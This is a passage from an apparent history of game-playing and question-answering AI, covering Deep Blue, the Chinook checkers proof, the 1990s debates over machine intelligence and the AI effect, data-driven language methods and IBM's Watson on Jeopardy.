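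Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credit several factors for the win, but nobody played matches with one factor removed at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown. Six games are also too few to establish which player was stronger. Heinz wanted at least a thousand to compare two versions of a program. The match did show that a machine could beat the world champion under tournament conditions. Evidence of machines' lasting superiority came later, on much cheaper hardware. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program Shredder 9 had passed human level by 2005 on an ordinary 1,200 MHz desktop processor.

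### Chinook and the checkers title

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began Chinook in 1989 to challenge the world checkers champion. The program had a library of opening moves that grandmasters had played, a deep alpha-beta search, and databases that gave the correct result for positions with few pieces. Chess programs usually have to estimate who is ahead in an endgame, but Chinook could look up the result once a line of play reached its databases.

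Chinook's opponent, Marion Tinsley, had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Chinook earned the right to play him for the title in 1990, and in 1992 he won their match narrowly, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. The first six games of their 1994 rematch were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness, and he died eight months later. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* describes Chinook as the first program to win a world championship against a human in any game. Chinook did win the title, but it never won a match against Tinsley. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) accepts that the unfinished match did not settle which of them was better, and says that by 1996 the program was much stronger than any living player.

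After Tinsley died, no further match could settle the question, though a proof could in a sense. If checkers was a draw with perfect play, a perfect Chinook would never lose, whereas even Tinsley had occasionally made losing mistakes.

### What it means to solve checkers

After Samuel's program won its game in the 1960s, people exaggerated the result until some claimed that checkers was "solved". Schaeffer and colleagues use the word far more strictly, and they distinguish three levels:

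- A game is ultra-weakly solved when somebody has proved what the result of perfect play is, without necessarily having a strategy that achieves it.
- It is weakly solved when there is also a strategy that achieves this result from the start of the game.
- It is strongly solved when the correct result is available for every position that can arise.

The 2007 proof weakly solved checkers, meaning that it provides a strategy with which either side can always get at least a draw. If the opponent blunders, the stored proof may not show how to win, because the researchers did not need that information to establish the draw.

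Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. A table built by working backward through all of them would have filled about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, which was impractical. Alpha-beta search alone, working forward from the start, would have had to examine about 10^21 positions on very optimistic assumptions, which would have taken more than a lifetime. The researchers made the proof feasible by working from both ends and joining the results.

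The backward part starts with one-piece positions, which the side with the piece has won. The program then works out the two-piece positions. Every line of play from these leads either to a one-piece position, whose result is already in the table, or to a repeated position, which is a draw. The program then does the same for three pieces, and so on. By 2005 the databases covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and took up 237 gigabytes. They record only whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw. One of the wins takes 279 half-moves to force, far beyond what any program could find by searching forward.

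The forward part started from the opening. A program called the manager kept track of the unfinished proof and chose the positions that most needed an answer for other programs, called solvers, to investigate. A solver first spent about 15 seconds on an ordinary Chinook search, 17 to 23 half-moves deep. If this didn't settle the position, it spent another 100 seconds on a method that always works next on whichever position looks easiest to settle. Because players must capture whenever they can, pieces disappear quickly, and the lines of play soon reach positions in the databases. The exact results for those positions were then passed back up the tree by minimax.

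The researchers proved that Black's opening move from square 9 to square 13 is worth exactly a draw. White has seven possible replies. One of them, from 22 to 17, leads to a draw, and each of the other six gives Black at least a draw, so White cannot do better than a draw. For each of Black's other six opening moves, the researchers only had to show that White could prevent Black from winning, not find the move's exact value. This usually meant finding a single good reply. Alpha-beta pruning saves work in the same way. The shortcut reduced the number of three-move openings needed for the proof from roughly 300 to 19.

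Chinook's fallible scores also helped to organize the work. The manager at first treated any position that Chinook scored highly enough as a win, and completed an outline of the proof on that assumption. It then repeatedly raised the required score until only proven wins counted, so a poor estimate could waste computing time but could not make the final proof wrong.

The stored proof has about 10^7 positions, each backed by a search of about 10^7 more. The forward search therefore examined about 10^14 positions, or about one in five million of the game's positions.

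Popular accounts disagree about how long this took and how many machines it used. *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007) gives 18 and a half years, ending in late April 2007, while IEEE Spectrum gives nearly 16. The longer figure fits the start in 1989 but includes a long pause. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the computation as almost continuous, yet report that it stopped after 1996, when the problem still looked too hard, and resumed in 2001. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Checkers Terminator* says the researchers used up to 50 computers at once. Their paper gives 50 as the average over the final year, and a peak of more than 200 processors in 1992.

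Nobody can check every step by hand. In an article by Kenneth Chang, Schaeffer calls the result a computational proof and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof". A single miscopied bit could have made the result wrong, and such errors occurred every few months. When the researchers caught one, they restarted the calculation from that point. Others have independently verified parts of the computation. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that an undetected error deep in the tree is very unlikely to change the value of the opening position, because the players usually have other adequate moves along the way.

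Chess has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology.

### Faster machines or better ideas

The checkers proof needed both faster computers and ideas about search. The team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute the databases for up to eight pieces, but only a month to repeat the work in 2001. Yet faster machines would not have made either of the simple approaches practical, because each still needed millions of times too much computation. Combining them was an idea about search, as was the scheme that packed an average of 154 positions into each byte while keeping them quick to look up.

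Several estimates for chess seem to conflict at first. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in compute explained 88 percent of the variation in the programs' strength, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including better algorithms. Each year, programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points and their compute grew by an average of 38 percent. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points.

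This probably gives compute too much credit. Programmers improved their methods while hardware got faster, so newer programs tend to have both advantages. A correlation between compute and strength can therefore include gains that came from better methods. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered chess and several other fields, estimated that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, which would be a third to a half of the total gain.

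Another way to separate the effects of better ideas and better hardware is to run a modern program at the speed of an old computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes such an experiment with Stockfish 8, released in 2016. Thompson and colleagues cite a similar study, in which a modern engine on a single 100 MHz personal computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Three years later, Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to reach that level. Old programs also become much stronger on new machines, so better ideas and better hardware can largely substitute for each other.

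The comparison has weaknesses. Ratings from different decades are hard to put on one scale, and the Stockfish experiment set Deep Blue's own rating at 2,900 "a bit arbitrarily". Also, although Stockfish would run on the old computer, nobody could have developed it there. Its developers decide which changes to keep by having versions of the program play enormous numbers of test games, and programmers in 1994 did not have the computing power for that. Some of the improvement that seems to come from ideas therefore comes from the computing power used to develop the program.

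Even so, the 1994 result is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines caught up with Kasparov simply by calculating more. With better methods, a far slower machine would have been enough. This weakens one argument for the difference view, that machine chess was only brute force, but it does little to support the continuum view, because most of the better methods were specific to chess.

### What was useful elsewhere

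Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern of steady gains from exponential increases in compute in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In weather forecasting, ten times the compute improves three-day forecasts by a third of a degree. But each of these fields has its own software, written by its own specialists. A faster computer helps all of them without making any of the programs more general.

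Schaeffer and colleagues, who built Chinook, report one specific use of their work outside games. A bioinformatics company adopted their research because biological computations also need fast access to very large data sets during a parallel search. They also say that search methods more generally have proved useful in optimization and planning. These are real benefits of game research, similar to those Shannon hoped for in 1950.

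IBM similarly says, in its history of Deep Blue, that it applied the machine's architecture to financial modelling, data mining and the simulation of molecules for drug research. Most of that architecture was already general-purpose. NASA's Pathfinder, which landed on Mars in 1997, used the same family of IBM processors. The custom chips made Deep Blue a chess champion, and their circuits had the rules of chess and the 8,000 features built in, so they could not have modelled a stock portfolio or even played checkers.

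In each case, people reused a technique or a type of hardware, but the program itself showed no transfer. Chinook's 39 trillion stored results apply only to the version of checkers popular in North America and the Commonwealth, in which a king moves one square at a time. In Russian draughts, played on a board of the same size, a king can cross the whole diagonal in one move, so Schaeffer's team would have had to compute the databases again from the start.

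## What Deep Blue's win was taken to show

Chinook's checkers title attracted little notice, but Deep Blue's games against Kasparov started a public argument about intelligence. The argument began in February 1996, when Deep Blue won the opening game of a match it went on to lose. According to the New York Times' *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, several cognitive scientists thought they had learned more about chess than about intelligence from this win. One of them was Douglas Hofstadter of Indiana University, whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn many people into AI.

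### Whether chess requires thought

In that book Hofstadter had treated chess as a creative activity, like writing music or literature. Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter* records his 1979 prediction that any AI able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. He expected only a general mind to have such skill. When a machine that could do nothing else acquired it, he changed his opinion of chess but not of machines. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the newspaper. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

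Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because its wings don't flap. Hofstadter compared thinking to flapping, which is one way of getting into the air, while McDermott compared it to flying, which is the result. The comparison doesn't show whether Deep Blue's method would also work outside chess, which is what matters for the dispute about general intelligence.

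Herbert Simon, who in 1957 had forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, told the New York Times that he had been wrong about the method as well as the date. He had expected computers to catch up through selectivity, a sense of where to look, and had not understood that brute force would be enough. He was still willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking. He thought people and Deep Blue both combined calculation with selectivity, in different proportions.

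The philosopher John Searle thought a machine's superiority at chess mattered no more than a pocket calculator's at arithmetic. He called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He also held that human intelligence requires consciousness, which is a separate issue from how general a machine is.

### Whether blind search can be intelligent

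Many commentators in 1997 argued that Deep Blue had no intelligence, because it searched millions of moves "blindly" without understanding the position. McDermott replied that they assumed intelligent behavior can come only from intelligent steps. An explanation of intelligence that relies on an intelligent step is incomplete, because that step still needs to be explained. A complete explanation must therefore end in steps that are not intelligent, such as the operations of single neurons, so the workings of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind as Deep Blue's.

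He also distrusted what people report about their own thinking. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the current position with 10,000 he has studied. The right one "just occurs" to him, so we call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it work through all 10,000 and would be much less impressed.

McDermott's argument is a good answer to the claim that blind search can never amount to intelligence, but it applies equally well to Searle's calculator, whose parts are also unintelligent. It removes a reason to deny that a machine is intelligent without giving any reason to think that it is. Deciding that requires looking at what the whole machine can do, as McDermott did. He called Deep Blue unintelligent "because it is so narrow", since it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Later in the article he settled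 on a "little bit" intelligent, which fits the view that intelligence is a continuum but puts Deep Blue very low on it.

McDermott went further, saying that if an unconscious process and an explicit program give essentially the same results, both are intelligent. But two methods can give the same results at chess and very different results elsewhere.

### What programmers gave up in order to win

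John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed a book on computer chess in Science's *AI as Sport* (1997). He used the example of chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He wrote that people would play almost as well as on a normal board, because they divide a position into regions, study each one, and then consider how they interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole, so they would be unable to search deeply on the wider board.

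A rough calculation supports McCarthy. If the wider board raised the number of legal moves from 35 to 140, a perfectly pruned search of 12 half-moves would take about 4^6 (roughly 4,000) times as much computation. With enough computation to search 12 half-moves on the normal board, a program could search only eight or nine on the wider one. He did not test how well people would play, but his example describes the kind of failure under small changes that the difference view predicts.

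McCarthy's larger complaint was about the direction of research. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy said that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." A machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to play world-class chess, and he thought this showed how little researchers understood.

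Besides dividing up the board, he named two human methods that programmers had tried and then abandoned. One was to consider only promising moves. Chess programs could do without this because a chess position has only about 40 moves, but a Go position can have 361. The other was analogy, which let an early Soviet program reject a move because a similar move had failed in a parallel position, unless it found a relevant difference. Without this method, the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times.

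McCarthy expected harder problems to require all three methods, and called dividing the board "absolutely necessary for Go". He was probably wrong that programmers would have to work out how to divide it. AlphaGo's designers did not write a routine for dividing the board, so either Go does not need one or the program learned something similar from examples.

Simon thought Deep Blue owed more to knowledge than McCarthy's complaint suggests. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two readings of the match. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata noted that Deep Blue had only doubled its speed since 1996. Each further half-move multiplied the work by four or five, so the extra speed let it search only a fraction of a half-move deeper. Yet grandmasters noticed a marked change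 in its play, especially in its ability to adapt to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata therefore attributed most of the improvement to better chess knowledge, including weights that changed with the type of position.

The match results weakly support their explanation. Deep Blue scored 2 points out of 6 in 1996 and 3½ in 1997. Taken at face value, that is a gain of about 180 rating points against the same opponent, while doubling a program's speed typically adds about 75. But two six-game matches are far too few to measure such a difference.

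Even if Simon and Munakata were right, they did not answer McCarthy, because knowing when a bishop is worth more does not help outside chess. They saw this limitation and wrote that programmers could not supply all the patterns that complex problems require, so machines would have to learn them on their own. McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

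### Moravec's paradox and the rising water

In 1988, Moravec described a paradox: machines match adults at checkers more easily than they match infants at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, so people do them well without conscious effort and mistake them for easy tasks. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. It feels difficult because we are bad at it, and a machine may not need to be very good to overtake us. If so, a win at chess is weak evidence of how soon machines will be able to do what a small child does.

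Arvind Narayanan has objected that Moravec's paradox reflects which problems AI researchers choose to work on, and does not predict which will be hard. Some of Moravec's figures support this objection. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that from 1960 to 1990 most AI programs ran on machines that carried out about one million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. Chess was the main visible exception, because its prestige attracted computer companies and their best hardware. Machines may have mastered chess before vision partly because chess programmers had far more compute.

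Moravec drew an optimistic conclusion from this. He described a landscape of human competence, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding this landscape. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had now reached the foothills, and he predicted that at the current rate it would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. This is the clearest early statement of the continuum view, which holds that growing computer performance will reach every human ability without having to cross a threshold.

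The physicist Max Tegmark later drew the landscape for his book *Life 3.0*. In his caption, which *AI: The Great Flood* (2023) reproduces, height represents difficulty for computers. That makes the picture true by definition, because any task that machines master late must have been high up. Moravec tied height to how good people are at a task, so his version could be false.

The picture depends on the computer being a universal machine, which people can reprogram for any task. Deep Blue is a poor example of this. Moravec estimated that its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, but only at chess, while its general-purpose part managed about 1,000 MIPS. He estimated that the retina does the work of 1,000 MIPS and multiplied by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get 100 million MIPS for the human brain. By these figures, Deep Blue's general-purpose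 part had a hundred-thousandth of the power of a brain. *Power and Presence*, a chapter of Moravec's 1998 book, calls chess "a thin slice of AI". He expected machines to match people in more common skills only once general-purpose computers had exceeded Deep Blue's specialized power.

Moravec nevertheless thought that Deep Blue supported his estimate for the brain. The machine had reached Kasparov's level with about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. Nobody had measured that efficiency, and the fraction depends heavily on the software. Later experiments indicated that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would play at Kasparov's level. Moravec rated personal computers of 1995 at 30 MIPS, which by the same reasoning would put Kasparov's efficiency at about one three-millionth.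 The computing power with which machines overtook people at chess is therefore not a reliable guide to how much they need for other tasks.

### The AI effect

IBM denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, which it took to mean imitating human thought. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997) reproduced the company's answers to frequently asked questions, including a "no" to whether Deep Blue used AI. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997), the computer scientist Richard Korf objected that AI had always been broader than imitating human thought. He argued that if any technique deserves the name, it is alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, which AI researchers had developed in the 1950s for problems like chess.

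Korf thought the name "artificial intelligence" had become an embarrassment after too many broken promises. Researchers in successful areas such as expert systems and computer vision had stopped describing their work as AI, which left the field "only with its failures" and with new, unproven areas.

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had quoted a well-known version attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Moravec suggested that the effect arises partly because people who know how a machine works see a series of mechanical steps, while those who see only its performance get an impression of intelligence. He predicted that the engineers who built advanced robots would be the last to admit that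 the robots had minds.

Lowering one's opinion of a task after a machine does it can be a reasonable response to evidence, though people often describe this "AI effect" as moving the goalposts. Suppose someone thinks a new chess machine has a 1 percent chance of being a general system, and that a general system would have a 90 percent chance of beating the champion. How a win should change the 1 percent estimate depends on how likely a narrow system would be to win. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such machines, of which 10 are general and 990 are narrow.

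| Chance that a narrow system wins | General systems that win | Narrow systems that win | Share of winners that are general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 9 of 108, about 8% |
| 90% | 9 | 891 | 9 of 900, or 1% |

If narrow systems seldom win, a win raises the chance that the system is general from 1 percent to about 8 percent. If the observer then learns that a narrow system would win 90 percent of the time, the chance goes back to 1 percent, because both kinds of system are equally likely to win.

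This is a fair description of what Hofstadter did in 1996. He had thought that no narrow system could beat a grandmaster, and he changed his mind when one did. His revision was sound because it rested on evidence about how the machine played. Raising the narrow system's chances merely because a machine had won, without finding out how, would have been bias. Anyone who had followed the experiments on search depth in the early 1980s already had reason to expect a fast, narrow machine to win eventually, and should have learned little about general intelligence from the match. IBM had no similar grounds for its denial, since it had discovered nothing new about alpha-beta search that would justify taking the name away.

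Repeated revisions should also make people doubt their own judgment. Someone who said that chess required general intelligence, then said the same of several other tasks, and was wrong each time should expect to be wrong about the next task too. Another win by a narrow machine would then be weaker evidence about generality, but this person's claims about what narrow machines will never do would also deserve less trust.

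One machine's success at three unrelated tasks is much stronger evidence of generality than three machines' success at one task each. Suppose the machine in the first row of the table also succeeds at an unrelated task without being rebuilt or retrained, and that a general system again has a 90 percent chance of success and a narrow one 10 percent. The probability that the machine is general rises from about 8 to 45 percent, and a third such success would raise it to 88 percent. The exact figures depend on assuming that a narrow system's successes are independent and on treating generality as all or nothing, contrary to the continuum view.

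### Hofstadter's change of mind

In 1996 Hofstadter still thought music, poetry and literature were beyond machines like Deep Blue, because they required a soul. He said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level. By 2023 he believed something like this was happening. In a podcast interview, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he had always thought machines could match the human mind in principle, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. Then supposedly unreachable goals "started toppling". His examples were Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, the Go programs, and systems that could translate, answer difficult questions and even write poetry. He said some of his core beliefs were collapsing and machines would soon eclipse humanity, perhaps in five years or in twenty.

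He thus came to count Deep Blue's win among the events that had undermined his beliefs, although in 1996 he had said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because one win by a chess machine has an obvious narrow explanation, while a language model that translates, answers questions and writes verse is harder to explain that way.

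The change was less sudden than it seemed. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a commentary on the interview, says that Hofstadter had voiced similar worries in private since at least 2014. In public he had been dismissive, writing in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* that people overestimated the language model GPT-3 because they asked it questions whose answers were already in public text. He thought questions that stretched its concepts would expose the "hollowness behind the scenes".

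Hofstadter was most surprised that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce deep thinking. His theory was that a self arises from "strange loops", in which a system represents itself. Readers of the commentary replied that language models do contain a kind of loop, because they add each new word to their input before computing the next. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, does not count this as self-reference. He writes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, although nobody had to build self-reference into them. If he is right, self-reference, one ingredient that critics had thought was missing, either was unnecessary or emerged from training.

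Hofstadter's new respect for the machines did not make him like or trust them. In a July 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which kwnorton quotes in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, he called them "repellent and threatening to humanity". The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities about the world. In May 2026 he published a short paper, "Is there an 'I' in AI?", in a Royal Society journal. According to kwnorton, the paper shows that his view has changed more than most people who quote him seem to know.

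## Large data and Watson's Jeopardy win, 2001 to 2022

Deep Blue's engineers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand, which was feasible because chess has exact rules and only six kinds of piece. English has hundreds of thousands of words, and even an incomplete English grammar is more than 1,700 pages long. Some researchers therefore argued that programs should learn language from enormous collections of text, even if the learning methods were crude.

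### More data or better algorithms

In 2001 most language researchers still developed and compared their programs on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. Banko and Brill used far more in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). Their programs had to choose the right word from a small set that writers often confuse, such as *then* and *than*. Most language tasks require people to mark the correct answers in the training text, but this one did not, because carefully edited text nearly always uses the right word.

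Banko and Brill collected a billion words of text from news articles, scientific abstracts and other sources, and trained four learning programs on increasing amounts of it. Three used the words near the missing word, along with short combinations of words and parts of speech. The fourth used only the words immediately before and after it. According to *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019), even a very simple program was still improving at a billion words, and the program that did worst with little text did well with orders of magnitude more.

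As with compute and chess ratings, each tenfold increase in text added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Suppose a crude program gets 80 percent right when trained on a million words and gains four points with each tenfold increase. With a billion words it gets 92 percent right, more than a better-designed program that gets 88 percent right with only a million.

In 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued more broadly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Early translation programs had relied on complicated grammatical rules, but by then the best ones consisted mostly of huge tables of memorized phrases. Engineers added a general rule only where it worked better than memorizing, as with dates. Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text.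 The text was full of misspellings and broken sentences, but it was a million times larger than the standard collection of the 1960s, and the researchers thought its size mattered more than its errors.

Sometimes a method that failed with little data worked with a lot. James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the hole with part of another photograph. The same algorithm gave poor results when it had thousands of photographs to draw on and quite good results when it had millions. Halevy and colleagues suggested that people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks about a billion examples cover nearly everything that matters. If so, a program that only memorizes could seem to understand ordinary cases and still fail on unusual ones.

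"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also explained why machines improved at translation and speech recognition before some tasks that look easier, such as labelling parts of speech. Translators and captioners produce matched inputs and outputs in their daily work. Nobody routinely labels the verbs in a newspaper, so researchers have to pay experts, who are slow and often disagree. The order in which machines master tasks therefore depends partly on which records people happen to keep, which is another reason to be careful about using that order to measure distance from general intelligence.

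In these examples, more data improved performance on one task at a time. A table of French phrases, for instance, cannot transcribe speech. The programs also needed far more experience than people do. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would take about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. Researchers could test whether more text would also widen the range of tasks only once they had large language models, whose developers measured how performance grew with scale.

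### Prediction and explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought this kind of success had little scientific value. At an MIT symposium in 2011, he said that statistical work on language had adopted a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data." Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* transcribes part of a 2010 lecture in which he used a comparison with physics to make a similar objection. He argued that a program may predict what people say without explaining why language works as it does. Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

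Chomsky's most precise argument dates from 1957 and concerns Markov chains, models that predict each word from a fixed number of words before it. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "she" however many times the speaker repeats "ever". A chain that uses only the previous five words cannot take the subject into account once five other words separate it from the verb, no matter how much text the chain is trained on.

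This argument proves that a particular method must fail, which the comparison with climbing a tree does not. Norvig accepts the proof but points out that it applies only to Markov chains. Probabilistic grammars represent a sentence as a tree, so they can link a verb to a distant subject, and they can also be trained on data.

Chomsky also gave the example "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are not. No one had encountered either sequence before, so he concluded that statistics could not tell them apart. But a statistical model can give unseen sequences small probabilities instead of zero. Norvig trained a crude model on books published from 1800 to 1954, before the example appeared, and it gave the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times higher. An earlier and better model by Fernando Pereira had given a ratio of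 200,000.

Norvig conceded more about explanation. He agreed that a model with billions of parameters is hard to make sense of, and called engineering success evidence, but not proof, that a model is scientifically right. One of his examples suggests that explanation can also matter for what a system can do. When the justices of the US Supreme Court convene, each shakes hands with all the others. A table can list the number of handshakes for zero to nine justices, and the formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the same numbers, including 36 for nine justices. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would still give the answer, 45, but the table would have no entry for it.

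The difference view implies that programs trained on data are like the table and will fail outside the range of their examples. But a program might learn the formula, or something equivalent, from the same data, and tests within that range cannot show which it has learned.

### How Watson answered a clue

On the quiz show Jeopardy, the host reads a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may respond. The contestant gains the clue's value for a correct response and loses it for a wrong one. Before Watson, IBM had a question-answering program called PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years. It ranked among the best in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation that used simpler questions. After a four-week effort to adapt it to Jeopardy, PIQUANT got 13 percent of 500 clues right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes Watson,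 the system that replaced it.

In a sample of 20,000 Jeopardy clues, the answers fell into 2,500 distinct types, and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Databases could directly supply the answers to fewer than 2 percent, so Watson relied mainly on text, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. Before the match, another program enlarged this collection by finding web pages related to each document and keeping the most informative passages. Watson had no internet connection during play.

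Ferrucci and colleagues discuss the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson first analyzed the sentence to determine that the answer was the person who received the pardon. It also identified "he" as the word the answer should replace, so that it could turn the clue into a statement and look for evidence that the statement was true.

Next, Watson searched its texts and databases and extracted several hundred candidate answers, including Nixon. This step favored quantity over accuracy because Watson could not recover an answer it missed here. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. Quick tests, such as checking whether a candidate was the right type of thing, then cut the list to about 100.

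For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue. For Nixon, it found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated how well the passages supported each candidate. One counted the important words that the clue and the passage shared, and another looked for similar sequences of words. These two would give Ford and Nixon almost the same score, because the passage contains both names. A third compared grammatical roles and gave Nixon a higher score, because he received the pardon.

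Watson then had to combine the scores. It learned how much weight to give each one by practicing on clues with known answers. The following numbers are invented, but they show how a learned weighting can separate the two men:

| Type of evidence | Weight | Score for Nixon | Score for Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Similar sequences | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Matching grammatical roles | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
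| Weighted total | | 4.2 | 2.1 |

If nine out of ten practice answers with totals near 4.2 had been correct, Watson's confidence in Nixon would be about 90 percent. The real system combined its scores in several stages and weighted them differently for different kinds of clue. It also merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", so that it would not rank them against each other.

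Finally, Watson decided whether to buzz. At 90 percent confidence, answering a $1,000 clue gains $800 on average, because the contestant wins $1,000 nine times in ten and loses $1,000 once. At 14 percent confidence, answering loses $720 on average. For a single clue in isolation, answering gains money on average whenever confidence is above 50 percent, but Watson's decision also depended on the state of the game.

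### Development and the 2011 match

The team measured precision, the share of attempted clues that a contestant gets right. Precision usually falls as a system attempts more clues, because it has to give answers it is less sure of.

| Contestant | Share of clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, after four weeks of adaptation | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
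| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winner of a televised game | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row | 62% | 92% |

The human figures are not strictly comparable with Watson's, because people could answer only when they beat their rivals to the buzzer. Even so, in three years about 20 researchers had brought Watson close to the level of human winners. By 2010 progress was slowing, because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected only a few clues.

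Compute was essential to this progress. An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut this to between three and five seconds. The machine that played on television had 2,880 processor threads and 16 terabytes of memory. The team had also run more than 5,500 experiments to find out which changes helped. These averaged about 2,000 processor-hours each, so one processor would have needed more than 1,200 years to run them all. But compute mattered largely because it let the team run many kinds of analysis and learn how to combine them. A baseline system using only text search could not reliably distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

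Watson played Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, in a match broadcast over three evenings in February 2011. It won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, as Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*. The margin probably exaggerates how much better Watson was at answering questions. When its confidence in an answer was high, it could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds of the signal, and in one round it was first on 24 of 30 clues. Rutter and Jennings could sometimes match this by anticipating the signal, but they risked a penalty for pressing too early. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, such as one showing a B-52 bomber, because Watson could not process them.

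Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the second evening. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second-largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Its confidence in Toronto was only 14 percent, with Chicago second at 11 percent, according to Darwinian Conservatism (2015). Watson had to answer because every contestant must respond to the final clue, but it had bet only $947.

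David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Markoff that Watson had learned not to rely heavily on category titles, because in its data the answers in categories like "U.S. Cities" were often people, countries or European cities. This weighting helped on most clues but led to a mistake on this one. The New Atlantis (2011) adds that neither the clue nor the category contains words strongly associated with Chicago, but that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports also knows the city is not American.

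The low confidence and small bet show that Watson had estimated its own reliability well. People make mistakes on Jeopardy too, but a person guessing at this clue would almost certainly have guessed an American city. The kind of error Watson made supported the difference view more than the number of its errors did. In MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), Boris Katz, an MIT researcher who had worked on question answering for decades, called Watson a great achievement but said that such blunders showed it was incapable of anything like human cognition.

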